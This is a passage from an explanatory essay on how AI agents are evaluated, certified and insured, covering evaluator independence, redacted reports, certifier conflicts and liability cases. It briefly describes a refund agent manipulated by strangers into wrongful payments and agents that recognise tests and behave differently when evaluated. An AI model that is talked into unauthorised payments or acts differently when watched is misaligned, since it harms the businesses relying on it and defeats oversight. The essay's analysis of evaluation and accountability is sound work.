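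These terms fall short of the employee-like access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the safety research group Nightingale objects that only two of the assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which might well deter an employee with something embarrassing to report. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

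Goodfire, by contrast, will study the internal workings of OpenAI's models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers make improvements. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. A firm that its client might buy would struggle to pass any strict test of independence, however good its work.

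Even so, both arrangements improve on earlier terms. The sample contracts that OpenAI published in 2025 required assessors to get its written approval before publishing anything. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the participating companies approved which non-public information METR could disclose. If an assessor may reveal that something was redacted, readers at least have a reason to ask what is missing.

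### A published verdict with most of the evidence missing

An evaluator with the right to publish may still have to withhold much of its evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), its first major report from inside Anthropic, examines how far AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The report discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

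A British parliamentary committee asked Anthropic for the full report. White (2026), who heads the company's UK and Ireland business, refused on 4 December because the material could help other AI developers move faster, but accepted that withholding it makes METR's work hard to verify. On the same day Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, asked for a confidential copy by 11 December, arguing that a good reason not to publish something doesn't justify withholding it from a committee that can read it in private.

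A certification scheme could have the certifier publish its decision and the main results, and let an insurer or regulator read the full evidence in confidence. Under OpenAI's terms, Transluce's unredacted findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That committee is independent of management, but it belongs to the organisation that Transluce is assessing.

METR's access revealed something that readers of Anthropic's public documents could not have known. In August Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators. The public statement was consistent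 with that number but sounded more reassuring. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Wording matters just as much near a certifier's pass mark. If the limit is a 2% failure rate, "below the limit" could describe an agent that fails 0.1% of the time or one that fails 1.97% of the time.

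### Is METR independent enough?

Anthropic accepts that its evaluators need independence as well as expertise, so they shouldn't own shares in the company. METR's rules are stricter in some respects. METR says it relies on donations, takes no money from AI companies and can't accept gifts from employees of the leading ones, but it uses a significant amount of free access to their models.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) considers this far from enough. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside. Gyges also rejects a comparison that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has drawn with the supervisors that governments place inside banks.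 Anthropic can end METR's access at any time, whereas a bank can't remove its supervisor.

METR's record is some evidence against the suspicion that it is too lenient with Anthropic. In a review of the company's February risk report, METR (2026) wrote: "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." It also criticised a staff survey the company had relied on, partly for its small sample. Anthropic gave METR more access five months later, which is encouraging, but one harsh review doesn't show what would happen if a finding threatened a product launch. The objection about power seems stronger than the one about friendships, because people in a small field will always know each other, whereas a law or a long contract could make access harder to revoke.

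### Who checks the assessors?

The White House accord doesn't define assessors' independence or qualifications and, as Desai points out, sets no rules for conflicts of interest. A firm could therefore help design a company's safety controls and then assess them. It could also agree to a narrow scope and issue a favourable report that customers mistake for a broader endorsement. Desai wants assessors to disclose their commercial relationships before they start, use defined criteria and submit to independent quality review.

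Desai's firm, Schellman, sells such assessments and would probably gain business from rules that favour accredited firms. But the argument doesn't depend on who makes it, and Schellman would have to meet the same rules.

AIUC-1, the private standard for agents described earlier, answers some of these questions but raises others. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, notes that the standard doesn't define an AI agent. The vendor therefore decides what counts as one and which of its tools and data the audit will cover. The vendor also chooses the auditor, and auditors compete for repeat business.

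AIUC has the most roles. It writes the standard, accredits the auditors (Schellman was the first), runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance for certified agents. Zeltser compares the arrangement with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond issuers paid the agencies that rated their bonds, and the ratings were often too high.

Zeltser still regards an AIUC-1 report as useful evidence that someone has tested an agent's controls. A buyer should follow up on the report, which a shop could do in an afternoon. The buyer should find out exactly which agent, model version and tools the audit covered, and ask for the latest quarterly retest, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit. The buyer should also ask what testing took place, because documents alone can satisfy some of the standard's requirements on safety and society.

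### Do insurers have better incentives?

AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business keeps them honest, because AIUC would lose money if a certified agent caused damage. The strength of that incentive depends on how much AIUC could lose. Suppose, with invented figures, that a certificate earns it $40,000 in fees and the policy pays up to $1 million. Passing a doubtful agent that has a 2% chance of causing a full claim costs AIUC $20,000 on average, so it still makes a profit. It would lose money on average only if the chance exceeded 4%. With cover of $5 million, that threshold would fall to 0.8%.

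The incentive disappears if the vendor takes the certificate but buys no insurance, or if the insurer passes most of the risk to other insurers. A shop therefore learns little from the fact that an insurer issued the certificate unless it also knows the amount insured and who bears the loss. An insurer that pays for the shop's wrongful refunds and hires its own evaluator would have a better incentive than one that earns fees from the agent's vendor.

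### Who is competent to test an agent?

Publishers restrict who may buy psychological tests. Pearson, one of the largest, uses three levels. Anyone may buy tests at the lowest level. The middle level generally requires a master's degree in a relevant field or equivalent training, and the highest generally requires a doctorate or a professional licence. The American Psychological Association's 2001 guidelines on test users distinguish general knowledge of measurement from knowledge of the particular setting, so someone qualified to test children in a school is not necessarily qualified to select police officers.

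Nothing similar restricts tests of AI agents, and the work calls for knowledge that few people combine. The mistakes in this table are invented.

| Knowledge | What an evaluator might miss without it |
|---|---|
| Psychometrics | A questionnaire has a reliability of 0.95 only because the model agrees with every item |
| Software and security | The agent's password allows changes to orders that its instructions forbid |
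| Language models | The agent was firmer than usual because the test's wording gave away its purpose |
| Refunds and consumer law | A customer with a faulty jacket may have legal rights after the shop's 30 days have passed |

An evaluator in the EU who lacked the last kind of knowledge could mark the agent down for helping a customer who was legally entitled to a remedy. The developer might then train the agent to refuse such customers.

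Desai agrees that neither a technical background nor one in assurance qualifies someone to assess every aspect of an AI system. The practical solution is a team in which a named person is responsible for each kind of judgement. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, who heads policy at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Evaluators with full access to a company could still miss a fault they don't know how to look for.

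Qualifications aren't enough to show that an evaluator is competent when there is no agreed method of evaluation. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it is premature to speak of "verifying" and "auditing" the risk that people lose control of AI, because companies don't make standardised claims that an outsider could test and nobody has an agreed way to measure whether a model would try to escape control. Cotra is on METR's technical staff but wrote in a personal capacity. An agent's refunds are easier to evaluate because the evaluator can count payments in a log, but there is also no agreed method for producing the resistance scores in a psychometric profile.

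An accreditation body could check evaluators more directly by testing them. Medical laboratories are tested with samples whose contents the organiser knows, and evaluators could similarly be given agents with a planted weakness. Suppose an evaluator must find at least nine of ten planted weaknesses to pass. One that detects 95% of such weaknesses would pass about 91% of the time, while one that detects 70% would pass about 15% of the time. The planted weaknesses would have to resemble real ones, and the organiser would need new ones each year.

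### Who pays for the wrongful refunds?

The refund agent in the opening example paid $180 to a persuasive stranger and then paid forty more strangers. If each payment was $180, the shop lost $7,380. The strangers who lied owe the money, but the shop may never find them. Its claims against everyone else depend on its contracts and on the law where it operates.

| Possible defendant | What the shop would probably have to show | Likely defence |
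|---|---|---|
| Developer | It broke a promise about the model, or hid a fault or an update that it had to disclose | It never claimed that the model was suitable for refunds, and its terms limit what it owes |
| Evaluator | It did the agreed tests carelessly | The client chose the scope |
| Certifier | It ignored its own standard or a warning sign | The certificate covered an older version, or nobody could have found the fault |

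The shop also has to show that careful work would have prevented the loss. If the strangers used a phrase that no competent evaluator would have thought of, an evaluator who skipped half the tests might still escape liability. If the first few payments appeared in the shop's own log within a day, a court could hold the shop responsible for most of the later ones.

Product liability law may not help a shop that loses money on refunds. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software as a product, but it compensates only individuals, for harms such as injury and damaged property.

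The shop's customers would bring any claim against the shop itself. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia held an airline liable for wrong information about bereavement fares that its website chatbot had given a passenger. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. If the refund agent wrongly tells an honest customer that no refund is due, the shop is similarly unlikely to avoid liability by pointing to the agent's certificate.

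### What courts asked of TÜV Rheinland

The best-known case about a certifier's liability concerns breast implants made by the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), which filled many of them with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. EU law required an outside body to approve PIP's quality system, and the German company TÜV Rheinland had done so. According to the European court's judgment, TÜV visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with notice, but never examined PIP's business records or ordered an inspection of the implants. The French authorities discovered the fraud in 2010.

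Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, sued TÜV for €40,000. She argued that delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP was not using the approved gel. The German court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what the law required, and in February 2017 the Court gave three answers:

1. A certifier had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, test the products or read the manufacturer's business records.
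2. If it had evidence that a product might not comply, it had to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations.
3. The rules aimed to protect patients, but national law decided whether a patient could claim damages from a certifier that broke them.

Schmitt lost in Germany that June because nothing had alerted TÜV to a problem. In another PIP case in 2020, however, Germany's highest civil court held that certifiers can in principle owe damages to patients. In France, a Toulon court found TÜV negligent in 2013, an appeal court reversed that in 2015, the highest court overturned the reversal in 2018, and the Paris appeal court again found negligence in 2021. TÜV had approved the same factory in all these cases, so the outcome depended heavily on what each court thought TÜV should have noticed.

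The second answer is the most useful for a certifier of agents. If a payment company forwards a dozen complaints about the refund agent, or the developer announces a new model version, the certifier can't safely wait for the annual audit. It should write down in advance which signals it will act on and keep a record of what it did.

The comparison is limited because TÜV had duties under EU law and the victims suffered physical harm, whereas a certificate for a refund agent is voluntary and the shop has lost only money. Courts are generally more reluctant to compensate purely financial losses when the claimant has no contract with the defendant. The shop could sue under a contract if it had paid for the certificate itself. An insurer or payment company that only relied on the certificate might have to show that the certifier expected it to do so.

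PIP's fraud also resembles the problem of agents that recognise a test, because the company knew when the inspectors were coming. EU rules now require unannounced visits to medical device manufacturers at least once every five years. For the same purpose, a certifier could send scripted customers to the live refund agent every week.

### Does a certificate make the shop careless?

A shop that trusts its certificate has a sensible reason to check less. Suppose staff reviews cost $800 a day and stop half of all wrongful refunds. The daily losses worked out earlier, for the test rate and the real one, lead to opposite decisions:

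| Improper payment rate | Daily loss without reviews | Saved by reviews | Worth $800? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | $600 | $300 | No |
| 5.75% | $2,300 | $1,150 | Yes |

If the certified rate of 1.5% is correct, dropping the reviews saves the shop $500 a day. If the true rate is 5.75%, dropping them leaves the shop $350 a day worse off and without the reviews that would have exposed the error.

Insurance can make this worse. A shop whose insurer pays 90% of each loss bears only $230 a day at the higher rate, so reviews would save it just $115 a day. It would drop them even if it knew the truth. An insurer can respond by making the shop bear a larger share of each loss or by requiring the reviews as a condition of cover. Nobody has measured whether certified agents get less supervision than others, but the incentive to cut supervision is strong enough that a certifier should require some monitoring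 for as long as the certificate lasts.

Contracts can settle who pays for a failure, but they can't transfer some duties. The shop decides what the agent may do and has to treat its customers lawfully, even if the agent is certified. Only the developer can disclose what it changed in the model. A certifier that hires an outside evaluator still has to judge whether the evidence is good enough, and withdraw the certificate when it learns that it isn't. The shop's most urgent duty is to be able to stop the agent, because the evaluator and the certifier won't be watching when the forty-first stranger asks for $180.
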